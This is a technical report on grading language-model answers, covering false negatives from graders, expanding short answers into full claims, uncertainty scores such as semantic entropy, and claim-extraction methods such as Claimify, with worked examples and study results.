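# Expanding Language-Model Answers Claim by Claim Before Grading Them

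## What is graded, and how a grader can be wrong

Researchers who test a language model on thousands of questions usually have a program grade the answers. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies "Paris". Any person would accept the reply, but a program that compares it with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" may reject it, because the reply lacks five of the sentence's six words and a bare name is not an assertion. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, ran a common type of comparison program on 1,000 such pairs, each made up of a correct full-sentence answer and the bare name it should match. The average score was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

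Expansion is meant to remove the mismatch before grading. A second language model rewrites the answer as a full statement using words from the question, so that "Paris" becomes "The capital of France is Paris". Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, split an answer into its separate claims and complete each one in this way. When this works, the grader stops rejecting correct answers for being short. But the second model may also add a fact that the answer did not contain, or make a wrong answer look enough like the right one to pass. Scores can therefore rise after expansion because grading has become more accurate or only because it has become more lenient.

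### The parts of an evaluation

In an evaluation, the model under test answers a question, sometimes more than once. A language model generates text partly at random, so ten runs on the same question can produce ten different texts, called sampled answers. For a quiz question, the grader compares the answer with a reference answer, which is the reply the dataset records as correct, often a single name. For a longer text, it compares the answer with evidence, such as a Wikipedia article. It then accepts or rejects the answer. The score summarizes the grader's verdicts over the whole test, most simply as the share accepted.

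Some graders count shared words, some compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and some ask another language model, the judge, for a verdict. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds with human verdicts on 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed most closely with the human verdicts.

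Word counting usually means an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. For "Paris" against the six-word sentence, those shares are 1 and 1/6, so the F1 score is 0.29. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) required an F1 above 0.5 for short answers, which this pair would not meet. Sentence-length answers nearly always overlap too little with a short reference to meet that threshold, so for those they instead had GPT-4 decide whether the answer and reference mean the same in the context of the question.

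### Scoring factuality

A grader can measure how much of what a model writes is right. It can mark a one-word answer right or wrong, but a longer text can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. It therefore grades atomic claims, short statements that each convey one piece of information. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" contains two such claims. A text's score is the number of claims that a chosen source supports divided by the total number of claims, so a biography with two supported claims out of three scores 66.7%.

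"Supported" is weaker than "true", and Min and colleagues chose it deliberately because sources conflict and readers trust different ones. A true claim counts as unsupported if the source doesn't mention it. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses the same notion, counting a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source undebatably backs it. So when the grader checks claims against evidence, a "correct" claim is one that the source actually supports.

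A claim taken out of its text can lose its meaning. A reader cannot check "Their best result was reaching the 2018 final" without knowing whose result it was and in which competition. Decontextualization adds the missing information to the sentence. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) requires that a reader be able to interpret the new sentence with no context, and that it be true in exactly the circumstances in which the original was true in its place. In the paper's example, "their" becomes "the Croatia national football team's", and "in the FIFA World Cup" is added. The definition does not cover what a sentence merely implies. As a reply to "Has Croatia ever won the World Cup?", the original sentence also implies "no", but the rewritten one need not. Expansion does a similar job with the question as its context, and the implied "no" may be what the grader has to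 find.

### Estimating uncertainty from agreement

The other use needs no reference answer. A model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer every time than when its answers vary, so disagreement among samples can be a sign of error. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, describe the usual steps: sample several answers to one question, compare them in pairs, and combine the comparisons into a single uncertainty score. In their example, the question is which city had Zeus as its patron god, and the samples "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth" contain only two different answers.

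Judging whether two texts give the same answer usually relies on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The service was launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service was launched in 1998", but the year alone does not entail the exact date. Two texts mean the same if each entails the other, as with "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris". Farquhar and colleagues point out that "Paris" by itself entails neither sentence, but entails both once the question is given.

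The program that estimates entailment is often an NLI (natural language inference) model. It takes two texts in a fixed order and returns three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neither. If the exact date comes first and the year second, a good NLI model puts most of the probability on entailment. Reversing the order moves most of it to "neither". Hoche and colleagues ran their 1,000 pairs through an NLI model.

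Farquhar and colleagues group samples that entail each other and compute the entropy of the groups, which rises as the samples spread over more meanings. The simplest variant uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. In the Zeus example the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so the entropy is −(2/3 ln 2/3 + 1/3 ln 1/3) = 0.64. If all three samples had named Olympia, the entropy would be zero. It is also zero when a model makes the same mistake in every sample, so the method can only catch errors that vary from sample to sample.

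Researchers test an uncertainty score against graded answers, usually by computing its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. For example, if two correct answers have scores of 0.2 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.9, three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

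AUARC instead measures how accurate the remaining answers are as the most uncertain ones are removed. In the same example, accuracy is 1/2 with all four answers, 2/3 with three, 1/2 with two and 1 with only the last. The average, 0.67, approximates the area under the curve. A useless score would on average leave accuracy at 0.5, and even a perfect ordering would reach only 0.79 because half the answers are wrong. AUARC therefore depends heavily on how often the model is right. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), semantic entropy has a similar AUROC on two question sets, 0.787 on TriviaQA and 0.750 on SQuAD, but its AUARC falls from 0.731 to 0.360.

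Both measures require knowing which answers are correct, and a grader usually decides this. An uncertainty study therefore compares samples with each other and an answer with the reference, and expansion can be used in either comparison. Santilli and colleagues show that grader errors unrelated to the uncertainty score favour no method and at worst pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors correlated with the score make some methods look better than they are.

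### Counting the grader's mistakes

Every graded item, whether an answer or a claim, is correct or wrong, and the grader accepts or rejects it.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is correct** | true positive | false negative |
| **Item is wrong** | false positive | true negative |

In this report, a true positive is a correct item that the grader accepts. Others reverse this convention. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, estimates a failure rate, so it treats a failure as the positive case. The true-positive rate is the share of correct items that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct items that it rejects. These rates sum to one, so when Da and colleagues write that raw answers lower the first and raise the second, they are making a single claim, and they do not measure the effect. The false-positive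 rate is the share of wrong items that the grader accepts, and it can't be calculated from the other two rates.

If p is the true share of correct items, then

**share accepted = p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate**

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, it accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them, where the first product is the share that are correct and accepted and the second is the share that are wrong and accepted. The resulting score is too high. If 90% are correct, the grader accepts 84%, so the score is too low. At 75%, the two errors cancel and the score is exactly right, although the grader still misjudges 15% of the answers.

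The same arithmetic shows why a rise in the score is weak evidence that expansion improved the grading. Suppose 60% of the answers in a test are correct, and the grader has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. It accepts 52% of the answers. If expansion raises the true-positive rate to 0.9 and leaves the false-positive rate unchanged, the grader accepts 58%. It also accepts 58% if expansion instead raises the false-positive rate to 0.25 and leaves the true-positive rate unchanged. Both changes bring the score closer to the true 60%, but only the first improves the grading.

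Anyone who knows both rates can solve the formula for p by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share accepted and dividing the result by the difference between the two rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The rates have to be measured on items that people have also labelled, and on the same kind of text as the score being corrected. Rates measured on raw answers cannot correct a score computed on expanded ones, because the purpose of expansion is to change those rates.

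### Three places where a match can go missing

The most familiar false negative occurs when a grader compares an answer with its reference. Da and colleagues take the question "How many students became heroes?", for which the reference is "Three". One sampled answer lists the names of the three students. It shares no words with the reference, so a grader that counts shared words gives it zero. People might also hesitate to accept it, since the question asked for a number, and Da and colleagues call the list "partially correct" at one point. Some rejections that look like plain grader errors are therefore errors only if the human standard is lenient enough.

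A grader can fail to match a claim to its evidence because of the claim's wording or because of where the grader looks. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims that human annotators had labelled unsupported, all by PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web, and found that 10% of the labels were wrong. One mislabelled claim said that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. The Wikipedia page on *Românul* confirms this, but Arbore's own page does not mention it. Expansion would not have helped there, because the claim was already complete. Expansion could help with "He was on its staff", which contains no name to search for.

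The third comparison is between two sampled answers. If the NLI model fails to match "Olympia" with the full sentence about Zeus, the three samples form three groups, and the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.10. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which their method separated samples that gave the year of a launch from samples that gave the exact date, and so treated the model as uncertain. This error is a missed agreement rather than a wrong grade, since nobody has yet judged which answer is correct. It can be checked by whether people would group the two samples together, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) scores automatic groupings against human ones.

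Missed agreements also occur between wrong answers. Two samples that name Madrid as the capital of France agree, so a good comparison should put them in one group. The comparison that Hoche and colleagues trained gives such a pair a similarity of 0.98. Correcting a false negative in a grade always makes that grade more accurate, but correcting a missed agreement lowers the uncertainty score, which improves the AUROC if the answer is right and worsens it if the answer is wrong.

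## Why correct answers that are short or vague get marked wrong

Expansion can get a rejected answer accepted only if the answer already contains the information the question asks for. Some short answers do, and omit only words already in the question. Others leave out some or all of that information.

| Kind of answer | Question | Reference | Answer | What expansion can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
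| Bare fragment | What is the capital of France? | Paris is the capital of France | "Paris" | The full statement |
| Unresolved pronoun | When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize? | 1911 | "She won it in 1911" | The full statement |
| List in place of a count | How many students became heroes? | Three | The names of three students | Who they were, but not the total |
| Partial answer | What were the two main factions in the English Civil War? | Royalists and Parliamentarians | "The Royalists" | One faction |
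| Coarser answer | When did the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge open? | 1964 | "The 1960s" | The decade |
| Nothing checkable | When did the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge open? | 1964 | "Quite some time ago" | Nothing |

A pronoun causes no trouble when the question names the person or thing it stands for, as in the Curie example. But if the question is "Who discovered radium?" and the model answers "She did, with her husband", an extender that replaces "She" with "Marie Curie" has answered the question for the model.

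Whether an answer is partial depends on the wording of the question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty measures, reworded a question that asked for both factions as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." "The Royalists" is a complete answer to the new question but only part of the answer to the original.

Some answers leave out most of the facts, and rewriting them in longer sentences cannot restore them. *FaaF* (Katranidis and Barany, 2024) used answers that GPT-3.5 had been told to make incomplete. Human annotators found that these answers supported only 8.5% of 281 facts drawn from full answers to the same questions.

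An answer can also be true but uninformative. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, give the example of answering "Earth" to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" They call an answer trivial if someone could give it without seeing the name in the question. Expanding "Earth" would produce "Fiona Lewis was born on Earth", which a fact-checker would have to accept.

### How each type of grader goes wrong

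A grader that counts shared words ignores the question, and it gives every word the same weight. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, show what follows with examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages:

| Reference | Answer | F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | No |
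| secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes, because the question asks which teachers are retiring |
| infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| no | He never graduated from the university | 0 | Yes |

A wrong answer gets the highest score and a right one gets the lowest, so no threshold can separate the acceptable answers from the rest. "The 1960s" also scores zero against "1964", just as "the 1860s" would.

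Expanding only the answer can lower its score. "Secondary school teachers are retiring the most" contains all three words of the reference but adds four others, so the F1 score falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The two are comparable only if the reference is expanded in the same way.

An NLI model has a different problem because it was trained on pairs of full sentences and usually gets the two texts without the question. Given only "Paris", it will probably put most of the probability on "neither". Expanding the answer solves this for fragments and for pronouns that refer to something in the question.

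Writing a coarser answer as a full sentence does not solve the problem. The year entails the decade but not the reverse, so a grader that requires entailment in both directions rejects "The bridge opened in the 1960s". A grader that only requires the reference to entail the answer would accept the decade, but it would also accept "The bridge opened in the twentieth century". The same is true of partial answers. The list of three students fails in both directions, because it does not establish that nobody else became a hero, and the number does not reveal the names.

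Yona and colleagues tested how coarser answers score under BLEURT, a related kind of grader. BLEURT is a trained model that scores how close two texts are in meaning but does not estimate entailment. Answers that matched the most detailed reference averaged 0.83. Answers that were correct only at a coarser level averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.26 average for wrong answers.

A language-model judge normally sees the question and can work out what a fragment means, but it may still reject the answer because its instructions demand completeness. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a judge instructed to give complete and accurate answers a score of 1 and all others 0, including partly correct ones. One question was where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The answer was "Melbourne", while the references name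 Moonee Ponds, a suburb of that city. Human annotators accepted the answer, but the judge gave it 0. Expanding it to "Dame Edna Everage comes from Melbourne" gives this judge no reason to change its verdict, because the suburb is still missing.

Other evaluations differ on whether to accept vague or incomplete answers. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific documents, the judges must reject responses that "omit required information". *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) lists "correct vagueness" and covering a subset of the reference among its grounds for acceptance. Both studies found their judges right about 92% of the time by their own standards. A vague answer such as "the 1960s" could therefore fail in one evaluation and pass in the other without either judge making a mistake.

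### Early studies of answer equivalence

Researchers documented false negatives well before current judges existed. Bulian and colleagues collected model answers that differed from the SQuAD reference and asked people whether each could replace it. An acceptable replacement had to keep all the relevant information and add nothing misleading or excessive, given the question and the passage. Across 23,260 ratings, people judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, so an answer that differed from the reference was more often acceptable than not. The 55% is not a false-negative rate, because the sample excludes every answer that matched the reference exactly.

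In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues judged whether answers were true instead of whether they matched a reference answer. They took 301 questions that people had typed into Google and gathered 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two annotators checked each answer, using a search engine if necessary, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact matching had rejected. The gap between the two methods was largest for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Without example answers to imitate, its accuracy was 12.6% by exact matching and 71.4% by human judgment.

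About half of the 493 answers meant the same as a reference answer but used different words. Another 20.6% answered questions with several possible answers, and 15.0% gave either more or less detail than the reference. One in ten was an explanatory sentence built around the reference rather than a short answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". A GPT-4 judge still rejected 137 of the 493. Most of those involved list questions, ambiguous questions or faulty references, which completing a fragment would not fix.

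The two studies apply different human standards to coarse answers. Kamalloo and colleagues accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as the date the United States flag gained its fiftieth star. Under Bulian and colleagues' definition, the year alone would normally be unacceptable in place of the full date because it omits relevant information. Rejecting "1960" would therefore be a false negative in the first study but normally a correct decision in the second.

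Yona and colleagues avoid this choice by scoring correctness and detail separately. A language model wrote increasingly general correct answers to each of 12,452 questions, such as "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England" for a birthplace. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any of these. Its informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the level it matches, counted from the most detailed, and λ sets how quickly the score falls as answers become more general. With λ = 0.5, the three places would score 1, 0.61 and 0.37 for informativeness.

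Accepting coarser answers raised measured accuracy by only about 5 percentage points when models answered normally, because they tended to give details even when the details were wrong. The gain was nearly 20 points when a model first sampled several answers and then stated only what they had in common. For instance, three samples with different days in 1958 became "1958". The number of false negatives caused by coarse answers therefore depends heavily on how often a system answers vaguely. Yona and colleagues also warn that coarse answers are easier to guess, since a Russian-sounding name, for example, suggests "Russia" as a birthplace.

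### How often current judges reject correct answers

Judges still reject correct answers in recent measurements, though the rates depend strongly on the sample. Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers by five systems from EVOUNA, the collection that came with *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023). Annotators labelled 400 of them, looking up the facts themselves without seeing the references. The table shows the average score each grader withheld from correct answers and the average score it gave to wrong ones. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, these are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The judges all used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and saw the question, the references and the answer.

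| Grader | Withheld from correct answers | Given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Acceptance if the answer contains a reference | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| Classifier trained on the ratings of Bulian and colleagues | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Judge, correct or incorrect | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Judge, five-point scale | 16.1% | 7.1% |

An ordinary sample would give lower false-negative rates, because Feng and colleagues deliberately took half of the answers from those that EVOUNA's reference-based labels mark as incorrect. About 30% of that half were factually correct. The rates are also not specific to short answers, since some of the systems replied in full sentences.

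A smaller test in the same study is more relevant here because it used two models instructed to give only a concise answer. People judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained a reference answer reduced the number of correct answers rejected to 19 but let two wrong answers through.

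*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar rate for a judge in a specialist field. GPT-4o, now an old model, graded its own answers to questions about Korean fire-safety law against official replies. Its instructions required an answer to be correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered wrong. The paper gives conflicting explanations for the rejections. The main discussion attributes them to answers that were consistent with the official reply but underspecified, while a closer analysis in the appendix finds that most rejected answers gave more detail than a concise official reply. Expansion might help with underspecified answers, but answers that already go beyond the reference don't need it.

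Judges also accept vague answers that they should reject. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) classified the errors in 900 outputs of a small Llama model. One category was underspecified answers, such as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" for a question about the Tudor monarchs whose reference answer includes the numerals. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the underspecified ones. Some weaker judges accepted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to quiz questions. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. So vagueness doesn't reliably show that a judge was too strict, and an extender that added the missing numerals would hide the fault that people had penalized.

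### Whether a strong judge needs expanded answers

A judge that is given the question already has every word an extender could take from it. If it is also given the reference, it should be able to interpret "Paris" as written, and expansion would only add computation and a chance of error.

For simple answers, the evidence supports this objection. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with exact rules on 70,431 model responses to exam questions whose answers are whole numbers. The verdicts agreed 99.31% of the time, and the judge was too strict on only 132 responses (0.19%). Whole numbers are the easiest case, because the answers can't differ in synonyms or level of detail.

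*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a reference answer contributes to a judge's accuracy. The judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) was 0.919 with the reference and 0.645 with neither the reference nor relevant background knowledge. With the reference, the judge wrongly faulted only 4.4% of correct answers, but this low rate was easy to achieve because correct answers in that test repeated the reference. Summaries can be good in many different ways, and for them a reference led the judge to fault more correct sentences, though this increase did not hold up across scoring methods.

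When a strong judge rejects a correct answer, the cause is often an incomplete or outdated reference. On 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used for development, a judge that saw only the references was too strict on 66 and too lenient on 5. Most of the strict errors occurred where the references were incomplete. In their later test, the correct-or-incorrect judge rejected the full-sentence answer "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus" because outdated references named Cleveland. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which grades by majority vote among three recent models, had the same problem during development, when many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing from the list of expected answers.

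Better evidence helps more in such cases. When Feng and colleagues added a short note of facts from Wikipedia, the five-point judge withheld 12.5% of the score from correct answers, down from 16.1%. A stronger model also helps. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, the average of the two error rates fell from 11–12% to 5–8%. However, the model declined to score between 54 and 82 of the 384 answers that people had labelled correct or incorrect, which its instructions allowed when the references were inconclusive.

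None of these studies graded the same answers before and after expansion, so they cannot rule out a small benefit for strong judges. Expansion is more likely to help graders that are not given the question, including word counts and most NLI models, and possibly small judges. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters and found that their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average. When they disagreed, the smaller judge was usually stricter and tended to reject unusual rewordings of a correct answer. Expansion may also be necessary when a grader checks each claim separately against evidence, because each claim then has to make sense without the question.

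### Choosing which answers to expand

An evaluator should expand an answer if the grader will not see the question, the missing words are all in the question, and the result is a statement that could be false. "Paris" and "She won it in 1911" qualify. "She did, with her husband" does not qualify as a reply to "Who discovered radium?", because the question doesn't contain the name. The blanking test of Yona and colleagues identifies answers such as "Earth", which would expand into statements that are true of anyone. The evaluator should not expand these or answers such as "Quite some time ago", and should record that they contain no usable answer.

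If the grader needs full sentences, a partial or coarser answer can become one, but only at its original level of detail. "The 1960s" can become "The bridge opened in the 1960s", but not "The bridge opened in 1964". Before looking at any results, the evaluator should decide whether such answers earn full, partial or no credit. The evaluator should also decide how to score a list given in place of a count, because someone has to count the names and judge whether the list claims to be complete.

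The choice of which answers to expand should depend only on the question and the answer, not on the reference or the grader's first verdict, so that "Madrid" gets the same treatment as "Paris". If an evaluator expands and regrades only the rejected answers, the share accepted can only rise or stay the same, no matter how many of the new acceptances are wrong.

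## Extracting claims from an answer

Before a grader can check an answer claim by claim, a program has to extract the claims from the text. Expansion can only complete the claims the program finds, so the grader never checks a fact that the program misses. If the program alters a fact, the grader checks something that was not in the answer.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that extracts claims in three stages. For each sentence, a language model selects what a fact-checker could verify, resolves ambiguities, and splits the result into claims.

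### From sentences to claims

Suppose someone asks "What did Marie Curie achieve in science?" and a model replies:

> Marie Curie is one of the most inspiring figures in science. She discovered polonium and radium with her husband Pierre in 1898. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911, a record that still motivates young researchers. Henri Becquerel and Pierre Curie shared the 1903 prize with her, having worked on uranium and radium. The 1911 award was for chemistry.

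Claimify's rules should turn this invented answer into five claims:

| Sentence | After selection and disambiguation | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because it is an opinion | None |
| 2 | Marie Curie discovered polonium and radium with her husband Pierre in 1898 | "Marie Curie discovered polonium with her husband Pierre in 1898"; the same for radium |
| 3 | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911 | "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903"; "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" |
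| 4 | Nothing, because readers could disagree about its meaning | None |
| 5 | The 1911 award was for chemistry | "The 1911 award [Marie Curie's Nobel Prize] was for chemistry" |

Claimify first splits the answer into sentences with a standard tool. At each stage the model receives the question and up to five preceding sentences, and during selection it also receives up to five following sentences.

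In the selection stage, the model keeps a sentence, drops it, or rewrites it without the parts that nobody could verify. It removes opinions, advice and speculation, so it drops the first sentence and cuts the remark about young researchers from the third. The model makes this decision three times for each sentence, and the sentence goes to the next stage if the model keeps or rewrites it at least twice.

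The disambiguation stage looks for words with an unclear referent and for grammar that allows more than one reading. "She" in the second sentence can only be Marie Curie. The fourth sentence could mean either that both men worked on both elements or that Becquerel worked on uranium and Pierre on radium. Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the context. Nothing in the answer shows which reading is right, so Claimify drops the whole sentence, including the unambiguous claim that the two men shared the prize. Metropolitansky and Larson write that earlier methods either ignore ambiguity or assume that the context always resolves it.

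The decomposition stage splits what is left into claims that make sense alone. It may add words implied by the question or context, in brackets. In the paper's example, the question asks for celebrities' views on the Middle East, and "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Inferred words are less reliable than the answer's own, so the brackets show a reviewer where to look for mistakes.

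The fifth sentence repeats a fact from the third. Metropolitansky and Larson removed duplicates only within a sentence, so their method would miss this one. A program could instead compare all the claims in the answer. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), for example, treats two claims as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.92. Duplicates matter because they give one fact extra weight. If the chemistry prize were an error, the answer would score 3/5 with the duplicate and 3/4 without it.

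Extraction prompts from 2026 follow a similar outline but have different priorities. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial assistants, limits each claim to one value, event, source attribution or mechanism and links it to the shortest piece of text that states it. The prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) instructs the model to favor recall over precision, which means keeping a doubtful claim rather than risking the loss of a good one. Claimify instead favors precision by not interpreting ambiguous sentences.

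*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the extraction model copy every claim as written, even an implausible one, so that it does not correct mistakes. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, gives the example of a text with the wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty. If the extraction model writes the right date, the grader accepts a claim that the model under test never made.

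### Testing claims for entailment and coverage

Extracted claims should follow from the answer (entailment) and together capture everything verifiable in it (coverage). In DecMetrics, Huang measures entailment as the share of claims that the original text entails. For coverage, a model joins the claims and estimates the probability that they support the original text.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested both properties on BingCheck, a set of 396 long answers from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. Three annotators labelled the 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim. Their agreement in the final round, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One annotator, who co-wrote the paper, settled the remaining disagreements in that round.

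The Claimify paper compares Claimify with three other extraction methods, all running on GPT-4o. VeriScore extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable. SAFE splits sentences and then adds context in a separate step, while DnD does both in one prompt. To measure coverage, a model broke each sentence into pieces of information, labelled each piece verifiable or not, and checked whether the extracted claims included it. This is stricter than checking whether a method extracted any claim from the sentence. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a method that extracts only "The American flag is iconic" has found a claim but missed both numbers.

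| Method | Claims tested for entailment | Claims entailed | Verifiable information captured | Unverifiable information left out | Sentences correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 63.7% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 79.0% |

VeriScore's claims almost always follow from the answer, but they omit 44% of the verifiable information. DnD captures the most, but it also extracts many opinions, and one in nine of its claims does not follow from the answer. Part of the gap in the last two columns comes from the prompts, because neither DnD's nor SAFE's includes instructions for sentences that contain no factual claim. SAFE extracted something from 98.7% of sentences, although the annotators found factual claims in only 63% of the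 sentences used for the coverage test.

Claimify has the best balance, but Metropolitansky and Larson measured its coverage only after removing the sentences it had found too ambiguous. Its coverage figures therefore don't include losses like that of the fourth Curie sentence. These losses cannot be large in this dataset, because ambiguous sentences and unusable ones, such as headings and fragments, together made up only 9% of the total.

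An NLI model given only the source sentence differed from the authors on whether that sentence entailed the claim in 32 of 80 cases. For example, it did not classify "However, it was not implemented until 1998" as entailing "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998", because the name appears one sentence earlier. Such a check would flag many correct expansions as invented. Adding the question and context reduced the differences to 12, and a prompted GPT-4o, also given both, differed on only 5. The claims that were truly not entailed often added outside knowledge, as when "Curiosity rover" became "NASA's Curiosity rover" although the answer did not mention NASA.

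A smaller check found similarly few invented claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims extracted from 15 responses and found one that misstated the response. Another 13 were correct but made no sense without their context, which expansion should fix.

Weak extraction models mainly err by missing claims. *Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, reports an extraction F1 score of 0.707 for a small model, Qwen3-4B, against 0.895 for o4-mini and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. The difference was mostly in recall. *Peerify* still used the small model because extraction involves many calls and the larger models cost more.

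### Testing whether missing context changes the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that reading a claim, the usual way to judge whether it has enough context, can lead people to overlook missing context or ask for context the claim doesn't need. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but its source sentence described his view in a podcast about electric vehicles. A fact-checker could find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and wrongly reject the claim. The claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete because it doesn't name the court, but only one court fits.

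They therefore test whether the missing context would change the verdict. A language model first writes a maximal version of the claim, adding as much context as the question and surrounding sentences provide, or reports that nothing is missing. A search program then gathers evidence for each version separately. Finally, a model judges whether each version's evidence supports it. If the original claim is supported, the model also judges whether the same evidence supports the maximal version.

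The table groups the seven possible outcomes into five. The figures come from the runs that used Google Search. The first three rows count as good results.

| Outcome | Claimify | DnD | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context was missing | 16.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| The original claim's evidence supports both versions | 53.4% | 54.4% | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Neither version has support | 10.8% | 11.2% | 10.7% | 9.8% |
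| Both have support, but the original claim's evidence does not support the maximal version | 7.9% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| The verdicts conflict | 11.5% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 11.9% |

The fourth row contains claims that pass for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, a sentence describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies, and the extracted claim is "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might find a page about a John Miller who designs buildings and count it as support. The extracted claim would then get the same verdict as the original sentence, but based on evidence about another man.

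Claimify does best overall, with about 81% good results against 78% for the others, a much smaller lead than it has in coverage. With every method, the verdicts conflict for roughly one claim in eight. The test also compares the verdicts with each other, not with the truth, so if a claim is true but both searches fail, the grader produces two false negatives and the test records a good result.

### Correct content that never reaches the grader

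A missed claim does not raise the grader's false-negative rate, because the grader never evaluates it. But missing a correct claim can lower the answer's score, and missing a wrong one can raise it. If the claim about the chemistry prize in the Curie answer were wrong, the four distinct claims would score 75%. Adding the two correct claims from the dropped sentence, that Becquerel shared the physics prize and that Pierre did, would raise the score to 83%.

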